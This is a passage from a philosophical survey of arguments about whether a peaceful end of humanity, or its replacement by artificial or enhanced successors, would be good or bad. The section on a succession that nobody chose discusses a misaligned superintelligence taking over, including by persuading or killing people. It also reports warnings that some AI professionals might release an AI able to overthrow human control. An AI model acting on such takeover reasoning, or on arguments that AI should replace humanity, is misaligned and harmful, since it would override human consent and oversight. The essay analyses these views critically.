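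Adding up well-being does not capture that duty. If the fourth generation's private goods were −2 instead of −4, its existence would raise the total to 19, because the three earlier generations would gain 3 between them. The total view then implies that people would make the world worse if they refused to create miserable children as a means of finishing their own projects. Few parents would accept that as a reason to have such children.

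The conflict may also be milder than the table suggests. People struggling to survive may have little time for their grandparents' symphonies. Handfield also allows that descendants can make earlier lives go worse, for example by committing terrible injustices. A third generation that foresaw this would lose less by stopping.

Handfield grants that someone could want humanity to continue because they care about how high its achievements eventually rise, but once the species has reached its peak, more time adds nothing to that height and might even make the overall record worse. The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks Muhammad Ali's boxing career would have been better without his last two fights, in which he performed far below his best. That may be true of a career, but people born after humanity's peak would have their own lives to enjoy, and it would be strange to prevent good lives in order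 to protect a record. Handfield gives more weight to the conservative wish to keep valuable things that already exist, but he expects this reason to stay about as strong as it is now while the reasons for ending humanity grow stronger.

### Whether conditions will become bad enough

The impartial case for ending humanity requires that conditions be bad for everyone who would come later. Hard times are not enough, because better ones may follow. Twenty generations at −4 followed by a thousand at 10 would still have a total of 9,920. Handfield therefore bases his prediction on astronomy rather than on climate change or war. In about five billion years the Sun will swell and engulf the Earth, which will have been too hot to live on for millions of years by then. The same would eventually happen in any similar system that people had settled.

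This evidence makes it certain that humanity will end, but not that people will be miserable before it does. If resources dwindled slowly, each generation could have fewer children than the last, and a small population might live well until shortly before its home became uninhabitable. Better-without would then apply only to the few people who would have been born at the end, and a deliberate ending would come only slightly before the natural one. Handfield answers a related worry, that bad prospects are a reason to improve later lives rather than prevent them. He agrees as long as people can improve those lives, but expects that one day they won't be able to.

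People also don't know how good the time before then will be. Mogensen points out that the philosopher Toby Ord's description of humanity's magnificent future is about what people could achieve. A generation that has children when it should have stopped makes them suffer, but those children can choose to have none themselves, whereas nobody can correct the mistake of stopping too early. So people would need very strong evidence before acting on Better-without. Handfield worries more that people will continue too long, because those who dread being last have a motive not to notice that the time to stop has come.

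### A painless end that nobody chose

Handfield's last generation kills no one. Its members live out their lives and choose not to have children. Some theories that call for reducing suffering seem not to permit people to refrain from killing in this way.

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that we aim for the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness. In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart replied with the case of a ruler who could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so destroying them would reduce suffering. On Popper's principle, the ruler would have a duty to do it. Smart thought we would rightly call the act wicked.

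A theory that counts only suffering must prefer painlessly killing everyone to letting them live out their lives without having children, though a negative utilitarian might hope to recommend the latter. Suppose the living have 40 units of suffering ahead of them and later generations would have 1,000. Universal childlessness would prevent the 1,000 units but not the 40, nor whatever the last people suffer from being last. Painless destruction would prevent all of this suffering.

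Popper's other two principles were to tolerate the tolerant and to resist tyranny, and the ruler surely breaks the second. Smart argued that we oppose even kindly tyrants because tyranny leads to misery in the long run, which could not happen here because no one would be left alive. He added that even if the principles held independently of reducing suffering, anyone who took reducing suffering seriously would let it override them. This second reply is hasty, because a doctor can take curing disease very seriously and still refuse to experiment on people without their consent.

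Smart suggested that utilitarians could explain why the killing is wicked by pointing to the happiness the victims would have had. Many others who raise his objection also favour ordinary utilitarianism, and Knutsson (2019) replies in *The world destruction argument* that their theory has implications that are at least as bad. If someone could painlessly kill everyone in a paradise with a total well-being of 1,000 and replace them with people whose total would be 1,001, an ordinary utilitarian would have to approve. Knutsson finds this worse than what negative utilitarianism implies, because killing to prevent suffering, such as putting down an injured animal, is among the least objectionable kinds of killing.

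But the injured animal may have only pain ahead of it, while most of the ruler's victims have lives they want to continue. Knutsson would not accept this contrast, because he denies that anyone's well-being is ever positive. He says that even his own greatest accomplishments have mainly brought relief. Readers will probably disagree, because they have enjoyed things such as meals and jokes. His comparison with ordinary utilitarianism is more successful, but it defends neither theory, since both could be wrong about killing.

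Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) changes the theory itself to recognise two basic needs, to avoid suffering and to run one's own life, and treats the frustration of either as equally bad. Ending humanity would be prudent, but not a duty, if everyone freely agreed to it, and nobody may end it for people who choose to continue. This avoids Smart's conclusion and gives consent a place in the theory, which Popper's principle did not.

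A remaining difficulty is that if people choose to continue humanity, their children will also suffer, without having agreed to it. Häyry recognises this and says that would-be parents have a strong but provisional duty not to have children. When the needs of different people conflict, his theory leaves the final verdict to considerations such as common sense and proportionality. Most readers will share his judgement that the ruler may not act, but in such conflicts he relies on common sense to decide much of what Popper wanted his own principle to decide.

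Another reply is that we can try to end suffering without ending the beings who suffer. The Conversation describes the nineteenth-century philosopher Eduard von Hartmann, who thought it was not enough for people to stop having children, since other self-conscious beings would evolve and suffer in their place. He concluded that humanity had a duty to abolish the whole universe. The article objects that he should have wanted to remove the causes of pain, which requires intelligent beings to survive. This is sensible advice in the real world, but it doesn't answer Smart's case against the theory, in which the ruler can end all human suffering today and a gradual cure would allow some of it to continue.

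### Crisp's hour of torture

In *Would extinction be so bad?* (2021), the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp raises a similar doubt about survival without assuming that happiness has no value. He imagines an asteroid that will end all sentient life on Earth unless you deflect it. To judge whether you should, he borrows a test from the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, in which you imagine living through every experience, painful and pleasant, that will occur if life goes on. Crisp would not be eager to live through them all.

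Since nobody can really imagine so many lives, Crisp then asks about a single hour of severe torture. You can either not exist at all, or go through that hour and then enjoy pleasures and other good things for some period. He thinks a person could reasonably refuse the hour, however good the period was. If that is because nothing good can make up for such an hour, it would be better for the asteroid to hit, since the future will otherwise contain a great many of these hours. Crisp claims only that extinction might be good, not that it would be. In a longer paper, *Pessimism about the Future*, he argues that this pessimism is no less reasonable than optimism or suspending judgement.

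One objection to the view that no amount of pleasure can make up for agony starts with a series of hours, each slightly more painful than the one before, that begins with a sore fingernail and ends with torture. Enough pleasure can make up for the first hour. If no amount can make up for the last, then at some point a tiny increase in pain must turn an hour that pleasure can make up for into one that it can't. Crisp replies that agony has a quality that milder pain lacks, and that we can recognise clear cases without finding the boundary, just as we know that some people are bald without knowing how many hairs would make them not bald. The comparison explains why the boundary could be hard to find, but not why crossing it should matter so much, since nobody thinks that one more hair could outweigh every other good thing about a person's appearance.

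Crisp also considers a very long and happy life in which the hour of agony is split into 3,600 separate seconds, spread far apart. Most people would surely prefer this life to none. He replies that we may be failing to grasp what all those seconds add up to. More convincingly, he also replies that much of the horror of torture lies in dread, humiliation and despair, which take time to experience.

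Crisp thinks his readers may underestimate how bad torture is, since few of them have experienced it. The Argentine journalist Jacobo Timerman, who survived torture, thought it was impossible to convey. The writer Harriet Martineau, who had a painful tumour, could remember after the pain passed that it had occurred, but not what it was like. People who have survived agony and are glad to be alive may not be reliable judges either, because Crisp suspects that they discount pain that is safely behind them. Someone in the middle of torture would probably discount happiness instead, so neither point of view is obviously the fair one.

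In a footnote, Crisp allows that some experience might be good enough to outweigh any amount of suffering. He finds this less plausible than his own claim about torture, and the two claims can't both be true. A reader who is unsure which to believe has no reason yet to prefer that the asteroid hit.

### From one person's choice to a whole world

Someone who would rather not exist than be tortured for an hour has chosen only for herself. In Lewis's test, one imagined person lives everybody's life, so her refusal also decides for people who might have chosen differently. Someone who had one terrible hour and sixty good years could be glad to have lived, and it seems presumptuous to tell her that the world would have been better without those years.

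But a person who dies under torture gains nothing from a stranger's happiness. Crisp quotes Schopenhauer's view that the joy of thousands could never make up for the anguish of one. Crisp's argument therefore becomes weaker when applied to people whose lives are good overall and stronger when applied to people whose lives are not, because pains and pleasures belong to different people.

The Mises Institute's *Anti-life Ethics* objects to Crisp's whole thought experiment because he judges the world from outside, as if he were God. But optimists who want to protect humanity for the sake of a happy future judge the world in the same way. The objection is fairer if it is about authority, since nobody has given Crisp's reader the right to decide whether everyone else should live.

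Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, considers whole lives instead of single hours. He discusses Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Some citizens walk away, and many readers sympathise with them. Mogensen thinks these readers sympathise because the city wrongs the child, rather than because they think no amount of happiness can outweigh such misery. He then imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, although helping her would destroy it. In this case, he no longer feels that the happiness is too little to justify leaving her there.

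Mogensen nevertheless finds an argument for a conclusion close to Crisp's. It has two main premises:

1. There is some number of tortured lives, such as ten billion, that is worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
2. However many good lives we add to the world, the addition is bad overall if we also add enough lives that are not worth living.

Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad ones. Then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion times a million slightly bad ones, which the first premise rules out. The same reasoning works for any number in place of a million, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives. By the second premise, some number of slightly bad lives, perhaps a trillion, would outweigh a billion wonderful lives. A single tortured life is worse than that trillion,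 so it would outweigh the billion wonderful lives too.

Mogensen does not ask readers to accept this. They could deny that we can always rank two populations as better, worse or equally good, which blocks the step from ten billion tortured lives to one. But ten billion such lives would still outweigh any amount of happiness. By one estimate, the expected number of future people is 10²⁸, so each person's chance of a tortured life would have to be below about one in a billion billion to keep the expected number of such lives under ten billion. Readers could instead reject the first premise and accept that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion tortured ones.

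Rejecting the second premise seems to require only that some human lives contain something, such as love or understanding, that no number of slightly bad lives could outweigh. This is easiest to believe if the slightly bad lives are very short and simple. Rejecting the premise would still leave some doubt about the future, because enough terrible lives could outweigh the wonderful ones.

These arguments rank outcomes, which does not settle what anyone may do. If you let the asteroid hit, billions of people who want to live will die. Crisp suggests that readers who would deflect it may be biased in favour of how things are. To correct for this, he asks whether they would let a new world containing billions of excruciating lives and billions of excellent ones come into existence. But someone can consistently refuse to create that world and still deflect the asteroid, because refusing to create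 people kills nobody. If the argument from torture supports any course of action, it supports universal childlessness much better than letting everyone die.

### May on animals and tragedy

The philosopher Todd May thinks humanity's end might be good because of the harm people do to animals. In a 2018 New York Times essay, which also appeared in Gulf News as *Would human extinction be a tragedy?*, he compares humanity to King Lear, who does wrong and still has our sympathy. People destroy habitats, change the climate and raise many millions of animals in misery on factory farms, but they also bring reason, art and science to the world. May tentatively concludes that humanity's disappearance could be a tragedy and still make the world better, which would make it regrettable but not bad in the terms used for the painless end.

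May asks how many people it would be right to sacrifice to save Shakespeare's works, and answers that even one would be too many. He then asks how much animal suffering our art and sciences could be worth, and thinks animals actually suffer far more than that. The example leaves out much of what would be lost if people died out, including the happiness of everyone who would have lived. In *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*, a summary of his later book, May counts this happiness in favor of humanity's survival.

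According to the same summary, Americans slaughter about 130 million pigs and eight billion chickens each year. It is harder to say how bad these animals' lives are. Knutsson reports that two specialists scored the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. One gave chickens raised for meat a 3 and the other gave them a −8, while both gave pigs negative scores. If the chickens' lives are only slightly bad, the verdict may depend on Mogensen's second premise, because so many slightly bad lives could outweigh all human happiness if enough small harms can always outweigh a large good.

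Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* finds a larger gap in the 2018 essay. May says that ending these wrongs would probably require ending the species, but he gives no argument for this. Industrial animal farming began within living memory, after humans had managed without it for some 200,000 years, so it is hardly an unavoidable part of human life. May's later view is that people can cut back factory farming and deforestation, though with difficulty, and that the world might be better off without humans if they don't.

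In *Better for Us if You Leave Now*, a review of the book in Daily Philosophy, Ian James Kidd argues that we can condemn cruelty without weighing human happiness against animal happiness, because it is enough to see that needless suffering is wrong. Kidd is gloomier than May about whether people will improve, but his point makes extinction a less obvious remedy, since cruelty most directly gives people reason to stop being cruel. He also asks whether humanity ought to stay and repair some of the damage it has done.

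Wild animals complicate May's forecast that suffering would fall sharply without us. Mogensen notes that a cod can produce a million or more young, almost all of which die early. If most such lives are bad, a planet with more room for wild animals could contain more suffering than it does now. Knutsson adds that no humans would be left to reduce it.

May does not recommend that people now alive die for the animals' sake. He says these people have a great deal to lose, whereas people who are never born have no lives to give up. The remaining option is to stop having children, but this would help farm animals only slowly. The last generation could go on eating meat for eighty years, while billions of animals lived and died on farms. Closing the farms would spare those animals much sooner, and people could still have children.

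## A peaceful end with artificial or enhanced successors

In the cases so far, nobody takes humanity's place. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that once people can build artificial beings whose lives are much better than human lives, they should let the human species die out and leave the Earth's resources to those beings.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. People would have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each human generation would be much smaller than the one before. The last humans would have the company of their artificial offspring as well as one another, so they need not be lonely. He doesn't claim that anyone has a duty to take part, and he accepts that a right to reproductive choice may permit people to keep having biological children. He concludes only that replacement would be the "good and decent thing" for the species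 to do.

### From sparing later generations to improving them

Shiller assumes that people will be able to give artificial minds whatever morally relevant traits they like, including consciousness, love and a sense of beauty. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings. People age, want things they can't have and treat one another cruelly because evolution shaped them to survive rather than to be happy, and a designer would not have to copy these traits.

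The moral part of the argument starts from the judgement that it is wrong to make later generations much worse off for a small gain to ourselves, even if our choice changes who will exist. Singer makes a similar judgement about cheap fuel. Shiller infers that we also ought to make later generations much better off when this requires a comparatively small sacrifice from us. He calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.

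Someone might accept the judgement but resist the inference, because lowering people's well-being seems worse than failing to raise it. Shiller replies that nobody can lower a future person's well-being if that person would not otherwise have existed, and that we can only choose between different groups of people with different levels of well-being. He adds that most large policies will do both good and harm in the far future, so a morality that gave weight only to the harm would forbid nearly all of them.

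The principle resembles Julian Savulescu's view that parents should select whichever of their possible children is likely to have the best life. Shiller extends this to a choice between kinds of being. Both principles apply only if people are going to create somebody, and neither is a reason to have a next generation at all. Someone who sees nothing wrong with Singer's party can therefore still agree with Shiller about who should come next.

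### Whether the better lives have to replace ours

Humans and artificial beings could also live side by side, but Shiller objects that resources are finite. Suppose the Earth can supply each generation with 1,000 units of resources. A human life uses 10 units and has a well-being of 10, while an artificial life uses 5 units and has a well-being of 20.

| Who lives | Humans | Artificial beings | Total well-being | Average well-being |
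|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Resources split equally | 50 | 100 | 2,500 | 16.7 |
| A small human community | 10 | 180 | 3,700 | 19.5 |
| Artificial beings only | 0 | 200 | 4,000 | 20 |

On the total view, the last row is best, but only because resources are scarce. If there were room for all 100 humans and all 200 artificial beings, the total would be 5,000 and the humans should stay. On the average view, it would still be better without the humans, because they would lower the average to 16.7.

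The total view favors the beings who get the most well-being from each unit of resources, and these may not be the beings with the best lives. Beings with a well-being of only 1 would have a higher total than any row of the table if each needed a fifth of a unit, since there could then be 5,000 of them. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, describes a version of Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion in which a hundred trillion AIs, each barely glad to exist, replace a billion joyful humans. Shiller's principle does not support this replacement, because it requires successors who live better than we do. A reader can therefore accept his argument and reject the total view.

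Narrow person-affecting views give no reason for replacement on the successors' behalf. If humanity continues, the artificial beings never exist, so none of them is worse off. Only the effects on people who exist anyway count, and these could be good or bad. Couples who long for a biological child would lose a great deal by giving one up. But Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that such offspring could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. The last humans might then keep much of what Scheffler expected them to lose. This supports having artificial offspring, but not giving up human ones. On broad person-affecting views, which hold that existence can benefit whoever comes to exist, replacement does better because it gives larger benefits to more beings.

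Shiller's premise that the living would give up little is most plausible for people who don't want biological children. If no one else takes part, humanity shrinks but doesn't die out. For humanity to end peacefully, the people who would give up the most also have to agree.

People who value humanity itself, as Frick does, have a reason to refuse, but that reason may require only a healthy human population, not a large one. Shiller comes close to granting this. In reply to the objection that humans add to the world's diversity, he says artificial beings could be more varied than we are, but people could also keep a token number of humans in small communities. In the table, reserving a tenth of the resources for these humans lowers the total from 4,000 to 3,700. This is a large concession, because his argument would then support making humanity much smaller, not ending it.

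Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have discussed a similar compromise, according to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a polemic against utilitarian influence in AI companies. Artificial beings with an enormous capacity for well-being would get 99.99 per cent of all resources, and humans 0.01 per cent. If total resources were a million times what humanity uses now, the human share would be a hundred times current use. AI Frontiers objects that the split still shows which side a utilitarian would choose if only one could survive. That is true of someone who is certain of the total view, but others may favour a split because they are uncertain and want an outcome that several moral theories can accept.

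### What would have to survive

Some philosophers would deny that Shiller's succession is an extinction. Finneron-Burns starts with the dictionary definition of humanity as all living human beings and tests it with three cases. In the first, a catastrophe leaves one man and one woman who can feed themselves but can never rebuild the population. In the second, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, and in the third, every human life becomes wretched. Human beings still exist in all three cases, but she expects many readers to feel that humanity has ended.

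This suggests that people care about what humans can do and enjoy, such as reasoning, culture and flourishing. Machines might do and enjoy the same things. Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and the philosopher Toby Ord would include any new moral agents we bring about. By these definitions, humanity could survive the death of the last human being.

Finneron-Burns rejects that result. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so replacement by machines is extinction however well the machines live. To explain why bodies might matter, she uses Bernard Williams's distinction between objective and subjective value. Whether humans or robots write symphonies makes no difference from the point of view of the universe, but it can still matter to us because we feel kinship with other humans.

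Shiller would call this kinship a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race. The comparison is not quite fair, because sexists and racists mistreat people who exist, while a couple who would rather have a human child than an artificial one mistreat nobody. Finneron-Burns's definition, however, has the awkward implication that if humanity goes extinct when every life becomes wretched, it comes back from extinction when conditions improve. It seems simpler to say that humanity survived the bad years without the things that make it valuable.

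Shiller considers the objection that people could improve human beings instead of replacing them. He answers that starting afresh will probably be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed to be repaired, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. If people try to improve humans anyway, it may be hard to say whether humanity has survived, and Frick leaves open what would count as its survival. For example, each generation might give its children slightly longer lives, steadier moods and a few more artificial parts, until after a hundred generations no biological human is left. The forum post *Unpicking Extinction* argues that gradual change of this kind is not bad, since people already alter their bodies with transplants, eye surgery and hormones.

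Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the ones that die. In the gradual case, a slightly different tree replaces each fallen oak, until the forest is all pine although nobody cut it down. Mogensen describes two ways to judge such a change. People who want to conserve what exists will ask how similar the descendants are to us in body and mind. People who care most about the values that will govern the future may ask instead whether the changes happened for good reasons. By the second test, descendants who looked odd to us would still be our heirs if good arguments had slowly persuaded them to treat animals better, but not if they had lost the capacity for grief because grieving workers were less productive.

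A difficulty with the second test is that each generation judges the next step with values that earlier steps have already altered. People who would be horrified by the whole change could have descendants who sincerely approve of every part of it.

### Counting how much of us the successors carry

Hendrycks's view, which he calls eigenism, makes similarity a matter of degree. It holds that an agent or community should multiply each being's well-being by how closely that being is connected to the agent or community, and then add up the results. A community's identity is a pattern of shared history, relationships, projects and laws. A being is connected to the community to the extent that it carries part of this pattern, and beings that carry the same part divide the credit for it.

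Suppose human descendants would carry 80 per cent of our community's present pattern and have a well-being of 10 each. If they share the credit for carrying that pattern equally, they score 0.8 × 10 = 8, however many of them there are. Artificial successors who knew our languages and sciences but little else might carry 20 per cent. With a well-being of 20 each, they would score 0.2 × 20 = 4. A trillion of them would also score 4, because each additional successor reduces the others' shares. Hendrycks can therefore resist the argument for replacing humanity with the hundred trillion barely contented AIs.

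But Shiller's argument doesn't depend on large numbers. In this example, eigenism would favour the successors if their well-being rose above 40, or if their well-being was 20 and they carried more than 40 per cent of the pattern. Eigenism therefore makes replacement harder to justify but does not rule it out. Hendrycks allows for artificial minds that join a community gradually, form lasting relationships in it and come to carry its history. He opposes the mass arrival of interchangeable newcomers who share almost none of that history.

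He compares an official who would replace a community for the sake of happier strangers with a mayor of Chicago who sells the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that feels intense bliss. The mayor betrays the people the office exists to serve. But this argument is about what a community's trustees may do, and it doesn't show that the world with the blissful computer would be worse. Shiller could also reply that humanity as a whole owes this kind of duty only to those who will exist in the future.

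### Successors who might feel nothing

All this assumes that the successors would have welfare. Shiller argues only briefly for artificial consciousness. If artificial parts can do everything neurons do, he says, people will be able to build beings that act as we do, and there will be considerable pressure to think that they also experience what we do. He considers it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know they were conscious. But he warns that this doubt does not settle his moral question, because a better understanding of minds might one day remove it.

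The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça proposed artificial successors as insurance, in case a catastrophe such as runaway climate change made humanity's end unavoidable. They seemed to allow that the successors might continue our psychology without being conscious. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), Erler doubts that such successors would have much value, since few people would want extra years as a sleepwalker, unaware of everything, even if they wrote brilliant novels or played superb chess in that state. Erler also asks how much value there would be in a world where unconscious systems made one discovery after another and no conscious being ever noticed.

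Some philosophers think that desires can matter without experience. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that digital minds might have strong desires but few conscious experiences, and that it is disputed whether such desires would be enough for strong claims about welfare. If they are, Erler's chess-playing sleepwalker is better off for winning, provided it wants to win. The example makes this hard to believe, though perhaps because we imagine ourselves asleep and missing something. Qureshi and Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Mogensen, warn that people could be badly mistaken about what it takes for an AI to matter, and that this could be among the largest moral errors in history.

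Even conscious successors might not live much better than we do. Forecasters sometimes expect digital minds to have far more welfare because they could run fast enough to fit years of experience into a day. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) notes that welfare might depend on clock time rather than experienced time, in which case speed would add nothing. Individual welfare might also have a natural ceiling not far above the human one.

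Doubt about whether artificial beings are conscious doesn't automatically count against replacing humans with them. In the earlier table, artificial beings have a total well-being of 4,000 if they are conscious and none if they are not, while humans have 1,000 for certain. Someone who maximises expected total well-being should prefer the artificial beings whenever the chance that they are conscious is above one in four. At 30 per cent, that person would accept a 70 per cent risk that no conscious beings would remain.

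Even by those numbers, waiting is better if more evidence is likely to come. With a thousand generations ahead, postponing the change by one generation loses at most 3,000 out of 4 million. An early mistake might never be discovered, because unconscious successors that behaved just like conscious ones would give one another no reason to suspect it.

The risk would be smaller if living people could become the successors themselves. Erler calls extinction "benign" when the species disappears but its members live on in another form. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) argues that a self with a life story could in principle survive changes to its parts, as long as the changes preserved its components and contents. But nobody has a method for moving a person from a brain to a machine, or evidence that experience would move too.

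Shiller more or less recommends that we create successors to hasten our extinction, on the grounds that we are imperfect. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) say we should not do this, though they still think successors would be worth creating.

### A succession that nobody chose

In Shiller's scenario, the last humans choose their successors, whereas a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people, with goals that conflict with theirs) might take over without their consent. Torres's three groups of positions distinguish between these cases in different ways.

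Equivalence theorists judge human extinction only by how it happens. They have no objection to Shiller's version if everyone really agrees to it, even if the successors turn out to feel nothing. They could also accept Torres's scenario, in which a superintelligence convinces everybody by sound argument to stop having children. If the system instead killed more than eight billion people, they would consider the killing an almost unimaginable catastrophe, made no less bad by anything the system later achieved.

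For further-loss theorists, how bad the end of humanity would be also depends on what replaces it. If the superintelligence has no experiences and nothing else of value, a peaceful handover to it could be nearly as bad as a massacre, because the whole future is lost either way. If it is conscious and flourishing, much of the future's value may survive. By Bostrom's definition, humanity itself might survive, although a massacre would still be an atrocity. Erler thinks a rogue system is unlikely to be a good successor. In the usual scenarios, it is a powerful tool, probably unconscious, that pursues a badly specified goal, for example by giving everyone cancer to find a cure quickly.

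Most pro-extinctionists condemn the killing but would think a world without humans better than this one. They may not welcome humanity's successors, however. Benatar would object less to unconscious machines, but his argument about pain applies to any being that can suffer, so even Shiller's very happy successors would be harmed by coming into existence unless their lives were free of pain.

Some people in the AI industry favour succession. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take humanity's place. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. AI Frontiers, which reports the estimate, warns that if voters decided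 to restrict AI, some of these professionals might release one able to overthrow human control.

Shiller's article does not support such an act, but his ban on force does not come from the total view. Someone who cares only about total well-being can object to a violent takeover because it would cause suffering or might go wrong. If the takeover were painless and the successors certain to flourish, those objections would disappear, as they do for Smart's ruler. To rule out force even then, a defender of replacement needs a separate principle about consent or killing.

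*Unpicking Extinction* objects to violent successors for a different reason, arguing that beings who murdered us could hardly be worthy of taking our place. That seems right about the murderers, but beings created a thousand years later would have killed nobody. A further-loss theorist could condemn the takeover and still be glad that these later beings had good lives.

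## Whether judgements about idealised extinction can be trusted

Most of the arguments so far start from a judgement about an imagined case, such as McMahan's judgement that it would be bad if everyone took Glover's drug. Philosophers usually report their own judgements and hope that readers share them. Psychologists have asked members of the public about similar cases, varying the details to see which ones change the answers.

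### What the public thinks

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted Parfit's three outcomes in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. The researchers lowered Parfit's figure of 99 per cent to 80 per cent so that humanity could plausibly recover from the second outcome.

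Participants first ranked the outcomes. Most put no catastrophe first and the death of everybody last. These participants then said which step was worse, the one from no catastrophe to the death of 80 per cent of people or the one from 80 per cent to everybody. People who choose the second step are treating extinction as far worse than a disaster humanity survives.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question, then repeated the study with 855 Americans. In one version, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. In a third, participants were reminded that humanity could recover from losing 80 per cent of its members and have a long future. In a fourth, they were told that if humanity survived, people would live for a very long time without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the share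 who thought the step from 80 per cent to everybody was worse.

| Version of the question | British participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and survival would bring a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

The top row shows that most people disagreed with Parfit, as he predicted. In Britain, the share who agreed with him doubled in the sterility version, which comes closest to a painless end. The American rise was smaller and not statistically significant.

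Participants could answer the sterility question differently without changing their view of extinction. Suppose someone counts each per cent of the population killed as 1 unit of badness, and the end of humanity as a further 40. Killing 80 per cent scores 80 and killing everybody scores 140, so going from 80 per cent to everybody adds 60, which is less than the first 80. If making someone sterile is a quarter as bad as killing them, sterilising 80 per cent scores 20 and sterilising everybody scores 65. Going from 80 per cent to everybody then adds 45, which is more than the first 20. This person gives humanity's end the same weight in both versions, but in the first the badness of the deaths outweighs it.

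However, universal sterility harms living people in ways that partial sterility does not. If a fifth of the population can still have children, there will be somebody to nurse the old. The participants were also not told that anyone had agreed to be sterilised. Someone who cares only about the living could find this catastrophe dreadful without objecting to the contented end that philosophers describe.

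The promise of a wonderful future had the largest effect, but that version also guaranteed that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe and added that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Some participants may have been thinking of the lost culture, as Frick might, and others of the lost happiness. Glover's case combines a harmless ending with the loss of a very good future, which none of the five versions did.

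In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked about extinction more directly, surveying two American samples and one Chinese sample. In each, between 66 and 70 per cent said that extinction in the next hundred years would be bad, fewer than one in ten said it would be good, and between 21 and 27 per cent said it would be neither. In an earlier survey by Schubert and colleagues, 78 per cent of American respondents called extinction bad, but they could choose only between "bad" and "not bad".

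Most participants in the later study had assumed that extinction would involve a catastrophe with great suffering. They thought painful extinction would be worse than painless extinction, but on average they considered both bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. A painless end removes only the last of these, so many participants seem to be further-loss theorists. But a painless extinction could still kill people who want to live, so the result is weaker evidence of how participants would judge a last generation that chooses to have no children and dies of old age.

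### Whether readers can accept the stipulations

Roberts doubts that a pill can supply well-being, and she finds it outlandish to suppose that people are not terribly bothered about being the last generation. She asks whether Glover's drug is "a case we can actually accept". A reader who shares these doubts may accept the case for the sake of argument but still imagine a miserable, childless world. The survey by Coleman and colleagues shows how easily people fill in such details, since participants assumed suffering that the question hadn't mentioned.

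The stipulation that a pill improves people's lives is at least a familiar idea, since medicines already relieve pain and depression. It is harder to imagine people who don't mind being the last generation, particularly if Scheffler is right that they would lose confidence in the value of much of what they did. Many people today are happy without children of their own, but their happiness is poor evidence about a world with no children, because they live among other people's children.

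Religious readers may be unable to accept that humanity could end. One reader commented under Daily Nous's invitation to Torres's survey that if Christianity is true, human beings will live forever. Torres agreed that nearly all the world's religions are incompatible with extinction in the biological sense, and said the survey tacitly assumed that they were false. Believers who try to imagine a permanent end therefore also have to imagine that their religion is false, and if they find the result bleak, they may be responding to a universe without God.

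The usual defence of these cases is that they are unrealistic on purpose. To find out whether a plant needs light, a gardener can put one of two similar plants in a cupboard and give both the same soil and water. Wild plants rarely lose only their light, but the comparison still shows what light does. Conditional extinction cases likewise leave out death, grief and injustice in order to isolate judgements about extinction itself.

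More realistic questions also have problems. One philosopher who took Torres's survey answered "neither agree nor disagree" to many questions because they depended on unknowable facts about the future, such as whether one outcome would contain more well-being than another. In an imagined case, the author can simply state how good later lives would be.

Roberts sets her doubts aside on similar grounds, but she does so to follow McMahan's argument, which starts by assuming that the ending is bad. The exercise therefore can't provide evidence that it is. It could do so only if she left that question open and then judged the ending.

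A conditional extinction case is better evidence when readers can reach a verdict without first assuming one. The unanimous decision to have no children meets this standard better than Glover's drug because readers have to imagine less. They have to imagine only people whose wishes differ from those of most people today, not a miraculous pill.

### Whether the verdict is about extinction

Readers who accept every stipulation may still be responding to something other than humanity's end. If all eight billion people agree to have no children, a reader may suspect a cult or a dictatorship, a suspicion that would be sensible in real life because agreement on that scale has never happened. Someone who thinks happiness from a pill is fake will dislike Glover's drug whether or not it causes infertility.

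Changing one detail at a time can help to separate these responses. Suppose the drug made people just as happy but left them fertile. Readers who still dislike it are objecting at least partly to the drug. Now suppose there is no drug, and the infertility comes with a long run of good harvests and good health. If readers object as strongly as before, the drug wasn't responsible for their objection.

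Comparing the drug, Singer's party and the unanimous decision provides a similar test. A reader who objects to all three can't be objecting only to drugs. But everybody agrees in all three cases, so the objection could still come from distrust of unanimity. A better test would be a world of scattered communities that don't know about one another. In each of them, people gradually lose interest in raising children, and the last community dies out a century after the first. Nobody has organised this or even agreed to it. If readers find this ending less sinister than the unanimous decision, some of their unease was about the agreement.

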